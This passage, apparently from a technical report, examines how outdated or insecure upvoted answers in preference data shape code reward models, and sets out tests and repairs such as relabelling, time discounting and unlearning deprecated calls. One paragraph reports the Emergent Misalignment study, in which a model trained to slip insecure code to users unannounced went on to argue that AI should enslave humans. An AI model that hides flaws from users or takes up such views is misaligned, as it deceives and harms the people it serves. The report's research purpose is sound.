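The comparison nevertheless shows that a model need not reproduce the faults of old answers, even if it has read many of them. In the earlier formula, current models may start with very low odds of storing a password as an MD5 fingerprint, in which case votes for MD5 would have little to amplify. Votes could do more damage by favoring an unsafe practice that models still use often, such as running commands unsafely.

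### How well people and reward models judge security

Replacing old votes with new human judgements would help only if people can recognise secure code. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 18 software developers. The test included 207 pairs of Python programs in which one program had a security weakness. GPT-4o had written the secure version, and a static analyser no longer flagged the weakness in it. Other pairs differed in correctness or speed.

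Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided. Each developer spent about 9 minutes on a security or speed pair and 6.8 minutes on a correctness pair. They left 15 to 40 per cent of the pairs unsolved, depending on the quality they were judging, and did better on correctness than on security or speed.

The developers' confidence ratings gave no sign of their mistakes. For security, 81 per cent of the ratings were "high" and the other 19 per cent were "very high". A reader who votes after trying an answer once has usually spent less time on its security than these developers did. However, some of the developers' apparent mistakes may have been the analyser's, because its verdict was treated as the correct answer.

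Liu and colleagues also trained models to choose between two programs. They took 20,641 training pairs from changes that programmers had made to their code, and another 41,595 from programs that a stronger model had criticised and revised. Training on these pairs raised accuracy by up to 28.8 per cent across the tests. The gain shows that models can learn to judge code from preference labels, but these labels came from edits and a model's criticism, so the result doesn't show what models would learn from votes.

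Reward models also judge security less accurately than correctness, as in the results from Paul and colleagues described earlier. Training them specifically for security can help. In *SecCodePRM* (2026), a reward model trained this way ranked 20 candidate programs for each task. Its top choices were both correct and secure more often than those selected using the probabilities from the model that wrote the programs. A general reward model also did better than those probabilities, but by less.

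### What nobody has tested

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of outdated or insecure labels derived from votes. The existing studies look at other stages of training, or at finished models in which all the stages are mixed together:

| Study | Stage of training it concerns | Did the researchers change the training data? |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Mainly pre-training | No |
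| Al-Kaswan and colleagues | Pre-training | No, they compared what models had already seen |
| Misra and colleagues | All stages together | No |
| Cipollone and colleagues | All stages together | No |
| Sharma and colleagues | All stages together | No |
| Rashidi | All stages together | No |
| Xia and Alalfi | Fine-tuning | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | Preference labels from edits and criticism | Yes |

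In *Bridging Generation and Training*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 114 papers on training data and the quality of generated code, and found that few studies change one property of a dataset while keeping the model and its use the same. The WorldPM experiments come closest to doing this for votes. They compared reward models trained on votes with ones that were not, but did not separate current labels from outdated ones.

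A controlled comparison would start with one audited set of pairs and train a reward model on each of four versions:

| Version | Pairs with an outdated or insecure winner |
|---|---|
| Original | Keep the vote label |
| Corrected | Reverse the label if the other answer is current and secure |
| Removed | Delete the pairs that the corrected version reverses |
| Control | Keep these pairs, but delete as many others of similar age and topic |

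The difference between the original and corrected versions shows the effect of the wrong labels. The control shows how much of any change in the third version comes from having fewer pairs. The researchers should train all four from the same starting model with the same settings, and repeat each run several times, because chance differences between runs could be as large as the effect.

They should then use each reward model to train a separate copy of the same language model, and count the deprecated calls and security weaknesses in its answers to new questions. They would need about 1,400 questions for each copy to detect a rise in deprecated calls from 30 to 35 per cent with reasonable reliability. The questions should involve functions with suitable replacements, because averaging over all programming questions could hide the effect.

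Some of the test questions should involve deprecated functions that appear in none of the corrected pairs. If the original labels increase the use of these functions too, the reward model has learned a general preference for older code. If they affect only the functions in the corrected pairs, correcting the most common cases might be enough.

The researchers should also repeat the comparison with an older starting model, because outdated labels may have little effect on a current one. If only the older model's behaviour changes, wrong votes were a bigger problem in 2021 than they are now.

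### Insecure code and wider misbehaviour

Fine-tuning on insecure code can also change a model's behaviour outside programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gave users insecure code without telling them. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a selected set of unrelated questions, for instance by arguing that AI should enslave humans. The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code matters. Later studies produced similar misbehaviour with bad medical advice. Upvoted answers may not have this effect, because only a minority are insecure, most of the people who wrote them were openly trying to help, and preference pairs normally train a model to judge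 answers rather than write them. The last reason is weaker for methods like Anthropic's, which also trained the model to predict the winning text. Nobody appears to have tested vote data for this effect, but it is a reason to watch for wider changes in behaviour.

### A test with minimal pairs

Anyone with access to a reward model can check whether it favours outdated or insecure code. The test uses minimal pairs, which are two answers that differ only in the call under test. For pandas, the two versions of the line might be:

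```python
df = df.append(new_row, ignore_index=True)
df = pd.concat([df, new_row], ignore_index=True)
```

Here `new_row` is a table with one row. The tester puts each line into an otherwise identical answer to the same question. To test for insecure code, the pair might be a database query built by joining pieces of text and one that uses a placeholder. It is best to remove comments from the code, as Liu and colleagues did, because a comment can make faulty code sound right.

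Each pair needs checking before use. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a test set built by running solutions on an old and a new version of the library and dropping those that passed on both. This is the right filter for removed functions. Deprecated functions that still work need a separate group of pairs, in which both answers run and the library's documentation advises against the function used in one of them. In a security pair, both answers should do the task on ordinary input, and only one should contain the weakness.

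The tester then scores both answers and counts how often the worse one wins:

```python
from collections import defaultdict

counts = defaultdict(lambda: [0, 0])
for p in pairs:
    old = reward(p.question, p.old_answer)
    new = reward(p.question, p.new_answer)
    counts[p.year][0] += old > new
    counts[p.year][1] += 1

for year, (wrong, total) in sorted(counts.items()):
    print(year, wrong / total)
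```

Testers can group results by the year in which the maintainers deprecated each call. This is more useful than a single average because, as *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026) points out, the deprecation date and the end of a model's training data together affect what the model could have seen. For insecure code, testers can use the year in which a standards body or a library's maintainers advised against the practice. Code that was never safe, such as a query open to SQL injection, belongs in a separate group.

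A second reward model, trained from the same starting point without the votes, shows how many of the errors come from the votes. These invented results show how to read the comparison:

| Year of deprecation | Wrong preferences, trained with votes | Wrong preferences, trained without votes |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | 24% | 15% |
| 2019–2021 | 38% | 20% |
| 2022–2024 | 55% | 46% |

Both models do worst on the most recent deprecations, probably because they started with little knowledge of them. Training on votes makes the largest difference in the middle row, where it adds 18 points. Without a second model, the test can still show that a reward model prefers old code, but not why.

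With 200 pairs in each row and only a few for each function, the margin of error is up to 7 points. The deprecated functions that He and Xiao traced would be a good source.

Two further checks guard against misleading results. The first is to include pairs in which one answer is longer for a harmless reason, such as a longer variable name, because the safe or current call is often longer and reward models can favour length. The second is to name an old version in some questions. If a question requires PyTorch 1.7, for example, `torch.svd` is the right choice because `torch.linalg.svd` first appeared in version 1.8. A reward model that still scores the newer function higher has learned to favour new names regardless of the question.

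If the reward model has already been used to train a language model, the tester should also examine that model's code. *Environment-Aware Code Generation* (2026) describes a strict score that accepts only current calls and a lenient one that also accepts deprecated calls that still work. On a set of code migration tasks, one system scored 50.0 per cent by the strict standard and 80.5 per cent by the lenient one, and an ordinary test would have reported only the higher figure.

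The tester should report the average reward gap along with the share of wrong preferences, because even a slight preference can have a large effect when β is small. With an average gap of 0.15 and a β of 0.05, the formula predicts that the share of answers containing a deprecated call would rise from 5 per cent to 51 per cent.

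## Repairing the data and the model

Someone who finds faulty labels can repair the preference pairs, the model trained on them, or both. The pairs should be repaired first, because otherwise every model later trained on them would learn the same faults. The repairs below are listed roughly in the order an auditor would try them.

### Dropping flagged pairs

The simplest repair is to delete each pair whose winning answer failed a check. Nobody has to judge the losing answer, and a dataset can probably spare a few per cent of its pairs. In WorldPM's filtering test, removing the pairs that another reward model disagreed with barely changed the benchmark scores.

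Deleting pairs won by outdated code affects the reward model differently depending on which pairs remain. Suppose `DataFrame.append` beats `pandas.concat` in 60 of 100 comparable pairs. Deleting those 60 leaves 40 pairs in which `concat` wins, so the model learns to prefer `concat`. If `append` had won all 100, deleting them would leave no pairs comparing the two, and the model would rely on what its starting language model had learned.

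Deleting every pair with an old winner removes far more good advice than bad, although it requires no checks. Suppose that in 60,000 of 100,000 pairs nobody has changed the winner's code since 2018, and that 8 per cent of those winners are outdated or insecure, compared with 3 per cent of the newer ones. Deleting the old pairs would remove 4,800 faulty winners and 55,200 sound ones, and would leave 1,200 faulty winners among the remaining 40,000.

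Some old pairs are still sound, such as those explaining what a left join returns in SQL or why `0.1 + 0.2` doesn't exactly equal 0.3 in most languages. Newer pairs may not replace them, because Stack Overflow's users close new questions that duplicate old ones. If a reward model were trained only on recent pairs, its data would include many questions about new frameworks and few about the basics.

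### Reversing labels

If the losing answer is current and secure, the auditor can reverse the label instead of deleting the pair, so that the model learns which answer is better. The auditor needs a test run, an analyser or an expert to justify the change, depending on the fault.

Repairing the data mainly takes expert time. In the study by Liu and colleagues, three reviewers each spent 9 minutes per security pair. At that rate, 1,000 pairs take 450 hours of reviewer time.

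Mistakenly reversing a good label does more harm than deleting it, because reversal turns it into a bad one. If a detector is as unreliable as DICOS was in its repeat test, reversing every label it flags would introduce far more errors than it removed.

For uncertain cases, the auditor can record a probability instead of a winner. If p is the probability that A is the better answer, the training penalty becomes:

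penalty = −p × log P(A preferred to B) − (1 − p) × log P(B preferred to A)

The penalty is lowest when the difference between the two rewards equals log(p / (1 − p)), which is about 2.2 for p = 0.9 and 0.4 for p = 0.6. At p = 0.5 the model learns to score the answers equally, whereas leaving the pair out would not train it to do so. The probabilities have to be estimated from a reviewed sample of alarms, since an analyser's own confidence may be wrong.

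### Giving older labels less weight

Vote decay can change which answer wins a pair. Another approach keeps every label but makes the older ones count for less during training. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, start from a version of the Bradley-Terry formula in which the reward depends on the time t of the judgement:

P(A preferred to B at time t) = sigmoid(r(A, t) − r(B, t))

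They want the rewards at the present time, T, but have only past judgements. They therefore train on all of them with a discount:

loss = sum over all pairs of −γ^(T − t − 1) × log sigmoid(r(winner, T) − r(loser, T))

The discount γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. Judgements from the latest period have full weight, and that weight is multiplied by γ for each period further back. As γ approaches 1, the loss approaches the ordinary one.

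For example, 100 judgements might compare an old method with a new one, with 70 from eight years ago favouring the old method and 30 from last year favouring the new one. Without a discount, the old method's reward settles 0.85 higher. With γ = 0.8 and time in years, each old judgement has a weight of 0.8⁷, or 0.21, so the 70 count as 14.7 against 30, and the new method's reward settles about 0.71 higher.

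Son and colleagues apply the discount to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO replaces the reward with a quantity calculated from the language model itself:

r(A) = τ × log(probability of A now / probability of A before training)

The constant τ (tau) plays the same role as β in the earlier formula for reinforcement learning. Subtracting one reward from the other cancels a term that depends only on the question. Putting this reward into the discounted loss gives non-stationary DPO, which takes about as much compute as ordinary DPO and adds one setting, γ.

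The researchers tested the method on existing datasets with simulated changes in preferences. In some tests they labelled the earlier pairs with one reward model and the later pairs with another, switching either suddenly or gradually. In others they used differences of opinion between groups of people. Models trained with the discount matched the later preferences significantly better than those trained with ordinary DPO, and did about as well when preferences hadn't changed.

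Those tests pose an easier problem than programming votes do. They simulated change by switching who or what supplied the labels, while advice on Stack Overflow changes function by function, and much of it never changes, so one value of γ can't suit both a web framework and the rules of arithmetic.

Like vote decay, discounting older judgements can't correct the data on a subject where all the judgements are equally old, because it leaves the balance between them unchanged. It only gives them less influence on the model than newer judgements on other subjects.

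To use the method on votes, an auditor needs a date for each label, but the votes behind one pair may span ten years. One solution is to make a separate comparison for each year with enough votes and label it with that year's winner. The auditor then has to watch for the effects of exposure and position described earlier, because a discount doesn't remove them.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), a later study of the same problem, followed people whose preferences shifted between sessions. For some of them, a model trained on earlier answers became less accurate over time in three of the four settings tested. This is better evidence than a simulation that preference drift harms a model, although the participants were making moral judgements rather than judging code.

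*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes leaving the model unchanged and showing it a few recent preferences, from which it infers the current reward. Choices alone turned out not to be enough, so the method also needs each person's response time. Stack Overflow's snapshots contain no comparable data.

### Adding the date and library version

An old answer may be right for the software of its time. The auditor can keep its label and add the missing information to the question:

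```text
Library: pandas 1.3. How do I add a row to a table?
Library: pandas 2.2. How do I add a row to a table?
```

The first copy of the question can keep the label from the votes, with `append` as the winner. The second needs the opposite label, because `append` no longer exists in pandas 2.2. The copies differ only in the pandas version, so a model trained on both has to use the version to get both right. This training directly gives the model a reward that varies over time, and unlike a discount, it doesn't weaken old advice that still holds.

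Much of the work can be automated with the version limits described earlier. But the version given in a question may have little effect on a model's output, as Cipollone and colleagues concluded from their tests of current models. The auditor should therefore check the trained reward model with questions that differ only in the version.

Every question in the dataset needs such a line. If only the questions whose winning answers are old had one, the model could learn to accept old code whenever a prompt mentions a version. Users rarely state their version, so anyone using the reward model for reinforcement learning has to add the current one to each prompt. Even then, a model trained on versions up to 2.2 has to extrapolate to the changes in 3.0.

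### Updating an answer from its comments

Sometimes neither answer in a pair is good enough, but a commenter has explained how to fix one of them. Bappon, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Aligned Enhancement of Programming Answers with LLMs Guided by User Feedback*, tested whether language models could make such repairs.

The researchers collected 246,541 answers about Python, Java, C# and JavaScript, of which 27,552 had both comments and edits. They sampled 1,000 answers and kept 790 that a person had revised in response to a comment. They then gave four models the question, the earlier version of the answer and the comments, and compared the models' output with the human revision.

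The researchers first had to identify which comments asked for an improvement. On answers with 6 to 13 comments, GPT-5 found 99 per cent of these requests but correctly dismissed only 33 per cent of the other comments. DeepSeek-V3.1 found 92 per cent of the requests and correctly dismissed 65 per cent of the other comments. The researchers chose DeepSeek-V3.1 for their browser tool, AUTOCOMBAT.

They then judged whether each revised answer had the same technical goal as the human revision. DeepSeek's answers fully matched that goal in 88 per cent of the 790 cases and partly matched it in 11 per cent. In a survey of 58 people, 84.5 per cent said they would use or recommend the tool.

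These results measure agreement with a human editor, which doesn't guarantee working code. In one example, a Java function should report whether a list contains at least two odd numbers. The human revision, as printed, never gives its counter a starting value, so it doesn't compile. Even with a starting value of zero, the function would require three odd numbers. DeepSeek's version was equivalent to the human revision and counted as a full success.

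The prompt also told the models to apply a requested change even if it looked incorrect. In another example, a commenter supplied code to mirror an image in the Opera browser, and DeepSeek copied it into the answer. The code sets the image's height to zero, so the image would disappear in versions of Opera that use that line.

An auditor should therefore drop that instruction from the prompt and run every updated answer on the current version. Checking the intent of the answers took Bappon and colleagues about 100 hours, or 8 minutes for each of the 790 cases. The method also cannot be used when nobody has commented on the fault, and the earlier studies found that this is common.

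A repaired answer has no votes of its own. The old label probably still holds if the auditor repaired the winner, but it is no longer reliable if the auditor repaired the loser, because the repaired answer might now be the better one. The old and new versions of an answer can also form a pair, as with fixes taken from edit histories.

### Supplying current documentation to a finished model

A developer whose language model already writes outdated code may not be able to retrain it. The least invasive remedy is to put current documentation in the prompt. This leaves the model unchanged and works with closed models, but it makes every request longer and requires retrieving the right page.

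Ashik and colleagues tested how well models follow such documentation when it contradicts what they learned in training. They collected 270 changes to Python libraries: 45 deprecations or removals, 128 modified functions and 97 new ones. Eleven models then wrote an example for each change, and the researchers ran the examples on the relevant library version. All the models' training data ended in 2023, before the library releases in the test.

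The 66 per cent success rate mentioned earlier leaves out programs that ignored the change altogether. Adding up the published counts gives the share of all 2,970 programs that followed the change, at least in part, and ran:

| Prompt | All changes | Deprecated or removed functions |
|---|---|---|
| Short description of the change | 34% | 31% |
| Description and documentation | 58% | 73% |
| The same, with instructions to reason and check the code | 67% | 78% |

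Documentation thus helped most with the kind of change that makes old answers outdated. But for modified functions, it lowered the share of CodeLlama-13B's programs that ran from 42 to 14 per cent. Adding instructions to reason and check the code raised that share to 64 per cent.

The failure breakdown from Ashik and colleagues only partly supports their view that the remaining failures come largely from old knowledge overriding the documentation. Of the 976 programs that failed with the best prompt, only about 56 failed because they used the old function, either alone or mixed with the new one. Another 82 ignored the documentation entirely. About 370 followed the change but crashed for unrelated reasons, such as syntax errors.

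Outdated knowledge may also explain some of the roughly 200 programs that called the right function with the wrong parameters. But many of the failures come from weak programming skill, which has improved in newer models. The GitHub Actions results suggest that the bigger problem for a current agent may be that it doesn't look up the documentation.

### Editing what a model knows about a function

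Correcting the output also avoids retraining. REPLACEAPI, a method from *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, checks a model's code for deprecated function names. When it finds one, it deletes the code from that point on, inserts the replacement's name and has the model continue. The model may still supply the old function's parameters, which is a problem for the many replacements that differ in more than name.

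Model editing changes the model so that it writes the replacement for an outdated function. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared ten editing methods on three code models of 1.3 to 3 billion parameters. AdaLoRA was the best at producing the replacement. It leaves the original weights alone and trains small additional matrices, giving more capacity to the layers that matter most. But in about half of unrelated tasks, it changed which functions the model called.

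Lin and colleagues therefore restricted the edits to fewer layers. For each deprecated function, they measured how strongly each layer affected the model's ability to write the replacement:

importance of a layer = average of (gradient of the loss)² over its editable parameters

The gradient measures how much a small change to a parameter would alter the loss on the replacement's name. Some layers scored highly for every function, and the researchers took this as a sign that these layers hold general knowledge. The new method, AdaLoRA-L, leaves them unchanged and edits only the layers that matter for the given function.

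After an edit, the three models wrote the replacement in 98 to 99 per cent of the cases they had been edited on, and in 74 to 84 per cent of other code samples that had previously led to the same deprecated call. They made the expected call in 80 to 88 per cent of unrelated tasks, compared with 49 to 55 per cent after fine-tuning with AdaLoRA. Each edit took 3.8 seconds on average, and scores on HumanEval hardly changed.

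In the different pieces of code, however, the whole line matched the original programmer's in only 10 to 21 per cent of cases. This understates the method's success, because other lines can also be correct, but the higher figures measure only whether the model wrote the right name. REPLACEAPI got the name right in more than 96 per cent of those cases, although it took about twice as long to generate an answer.

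AdaLoRA-L is efficient for single edits but unsuitable for working through a long table of deprecations. Three of the same researchers later tested it on bulk edits in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, and it ruined the models' general ability. Three models' HumanEval scores fell from 52, 32 and 57 per cent to 4, 7 and 0. A developer with one urgent function to fix might still use the method.

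### Unlearning deprecated calls

Unlearning trains a model to stop producing something without requiring a particular replacement. This can suit code, because a task often has several good solutions. In one example from *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, a model gave five different completions for a function that checks an object's position. One used the deprecated `torch.norm`, one used its replacement, and three used other functions.

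MUDAPIBench tests whether a model stops using a deprecated call, both in the training prompts and in new ones. To build it, the researchers started with the 145 replacements for deprecated calls in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*. They kept a prompt only if the model used the deprecated call in at least one of five attempts, which left 81 replacements and more than 7,000 cases across three models with 1.3 to 3 billion parameters.

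Of the eight unlearning methods they compared, they favoured Gradient Difference. It minimises:

loss on code to keep − loss on code with the deprecated call

The first part keeps the model good at writing other code, and the second makes the deprecated call less likely. The code to keep came from the same model's attempts that avoided the deprecated call. The next table gives averages for the three models on prompts they hadn't trained on:

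| Method | Deprecated call | Replacement | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 30.8% | 17.1% | 47.0% |
| Gradient Difference | 3.7% | 23.5% | 46.8% |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 13.7% | 23.8% | 48.2% |
| Training on random labels | 0.3% | 0.3% | 6.3% |
| AdaLoRA-L, in bulk | 0.5% | 66.4% | 3.9% |

Training on random labels removed the deprecated calls by wrecking the model. Negative Preference Optimization lowers the probability of the unwanted code relative to the original model. It did less damage to unrelated code than Gradient Difference but left nearly four times as many deprecated calls. Gradient Difference is the better choice if the calls no longer work, but someone removing calls that still run might prefer Negative Preference Optimization.

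A model that learns to avoid deprecated calls doesn't necessarily write the right ones instead. After Gradient Difference, StarCoder2's use of deprecated calls fell by 24 percentage points on new prompts, but its use of the replacements rose by less than 1 point. The researchers didn't run the code to check whether the other functions it wrote were good alternatives or mistakes.

Training took an average of 8.3 hours on one graphics card. The deprecated call still appeared in 14 to 21 per cent of completions for SciPy, compared with 0.5 to 2.4 per cent for TensorFlow.

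The method also worked less well on functions deprecated after the model's training data ended. StarCoder2 still used 16 per cent of those calls, against 3.5 per cent for earlier deprecations, and for DeepSeek-Coder the figures were 12 and 1.7 per cent. The researchers suggest that the models had only seen the newer group treated as good practice. These figures come from three functions for one model and seven for the other, so the gap could be due to quirks of those functions. If the gap is real, unlearning works least well on the deprecations for which developers are most likely to need it.

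Tran, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs*, tried to make models adopt the replacement as well. Their method, CURE, adds a second penalty to an existing unlearning method:

−log sigmoid(average log-probability of the replacement code − average log-probability of the deprecated code)

The method again uses the Bradley-Terry penalty, with the average log-probability per token as the reward. It effectively trains the model on preference pairs in which the updated code always wins. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, wrote many of the winning versions.

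On the cases used for training, StarCoder2 originally wrote the deprecated call 57 per cent of the time and the replacement 7 per cent. Unlearning alone reduced the deprecated call to 12 per cent and raised the replacement to 19 per cent, while CURE brought them to 4 and 52 per cent. The improvement was smaller on new code, where unlearning alone raised the use of replacements by 30 per cent in relative terms and CURE by 40 per cent.

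The version of CURE with these results lowered StarCoder2's HumanEval score from 18.0 to 15.2 per cent, a relative fall of about 16 per cent, and DeepSeek-Coder's from 41.8 to 40.4 per cent. Tran and colleagues describe the loss of general ability as minor, but it was noticeable for StarCoder2.

### Choosing a repair for the model

For most developers, supplying documentation and running the code is the sensible first step. Unlearning makes more sense for an open model that has to work quickly or without access to documentation. Either way, the developer needs a current list of deprecated functions and has to repeat the work when it changes.

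None of these experiments covered security weaknesses. A database query built by joining text is unsafe because of how its parts are combined, so there is no single function name to remove from the model. Analysing the model's output, or training it on pairs of insecure and repaired code, is more likely to help.

The experiments didn't start with models trained on preference votes either. If reinforcement learning on old votes caused the problem, the developer should repair the reward model before training the language model further. Otherwise, training against the old reward model could undo part of the unlearning.

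### A repair plan for 100,000 pairs

The numbers in this plan are hypothetical, but they show how the repairs to the data fit together. The auditor begins by running the automatic checks on both answers in every pair. Each pair goes into the first row that applies:

| Result | Pairs | Action |
|---|---|---|
| The question requires an older version, and the winner works on it | 4,000 | Add the version and keep the label |
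| The winner fails today because of a removed function; the loser works | 2,000 | Reverse the label |
| The winner fails today, and so does the loser | 3,000 | Drop |
| The winner uses a deprecated call; the loser uses its replacement and gives the same result | 1,000 | Reverse the label and record the reason |
| Only the winner has a security alarm | 1,500 | Ask reviewers |
| The evidence is unclear, such as a complaint in a comment | 2,500 | Drop |
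| No problem found | 86,000 | Keep |

Dropping the unclear pairs loses some good labels, but judging them would take too long. Zhou and Walker estimate 30 minutes per answer, so the 5,000 answers would take 2,500 hours.

The 1,500 security alarms deserve more attention because each confirmed flaw could be dangerous. Suppose reviewers find that 375 are false alarms and keep those labels. They reverse 900 labels where the losing answer is secure and answers the question, and drop the other 225 pairs. The final count is:

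| Treatment | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Dropped | 5,725 |
| Relabelled | 3,900 |
| Kept with an older version added to the question | 4,000 |
| Kept with the original label | 86,375 |

The repaired dataset has 94,275 pairs. Every question in it has a version line, which gives the version used in the checks unless the question requires an older one.

The human work has three parts:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
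| Three reviewers judge each of the 1,500 security alarms, at 9 minutes each | 675 hours |
| One reviewer checks 300 of the 3,000 automatic reversals, at 9 minutes each | 45 hours |
| One reviewer examines 300 winners with no reported problem, at 30 minutes each | 150 hours |

The total is 870 hours, or about 22 weeks of full-time work for one person. The auditor could save 300 of those hours by having one reviewer read every security alarm and the other two read only the hardest third.

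If more than 15 of the 300 sampled reversals are wrong, the auditor should find out which rule caused the mistakes and drop the pairs it affected. The last sample is used to estimate how many faults the checks missed. If 6 of its 300 winners turn out to be outdated or insecure, that is 2 per cent, or about 1,700 of the 86,000 pairs, though the true number could plausibly be between 800 and 3,700. There could then be almost as many undetected faults as reversed labels, and improving the checks would be a better use of effort than reviewing more alarms.

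The auditor should next train one reward model on the repaired pairs and another on the originals, then run the minimal-pair test on both. If the results are similar, the problem may come from the starting language model, or the checks may have missed the calls used in the test. In either case, dropping more pairs at random won't help.

The timing of the next audit should depend on events as well as the calendar. The auditor might repeat the full checks for a library once 500 winning answers, or 0.5 per cent of the original pairs, call functions that its newer releases have deprecated or removed. When security advice changes, the auditor should immediately search for the affected answers, however few there are. The auditor should also check new pairs before anyone adds them. If none of this happens within a year, the auditor should still review a fresh random sample.
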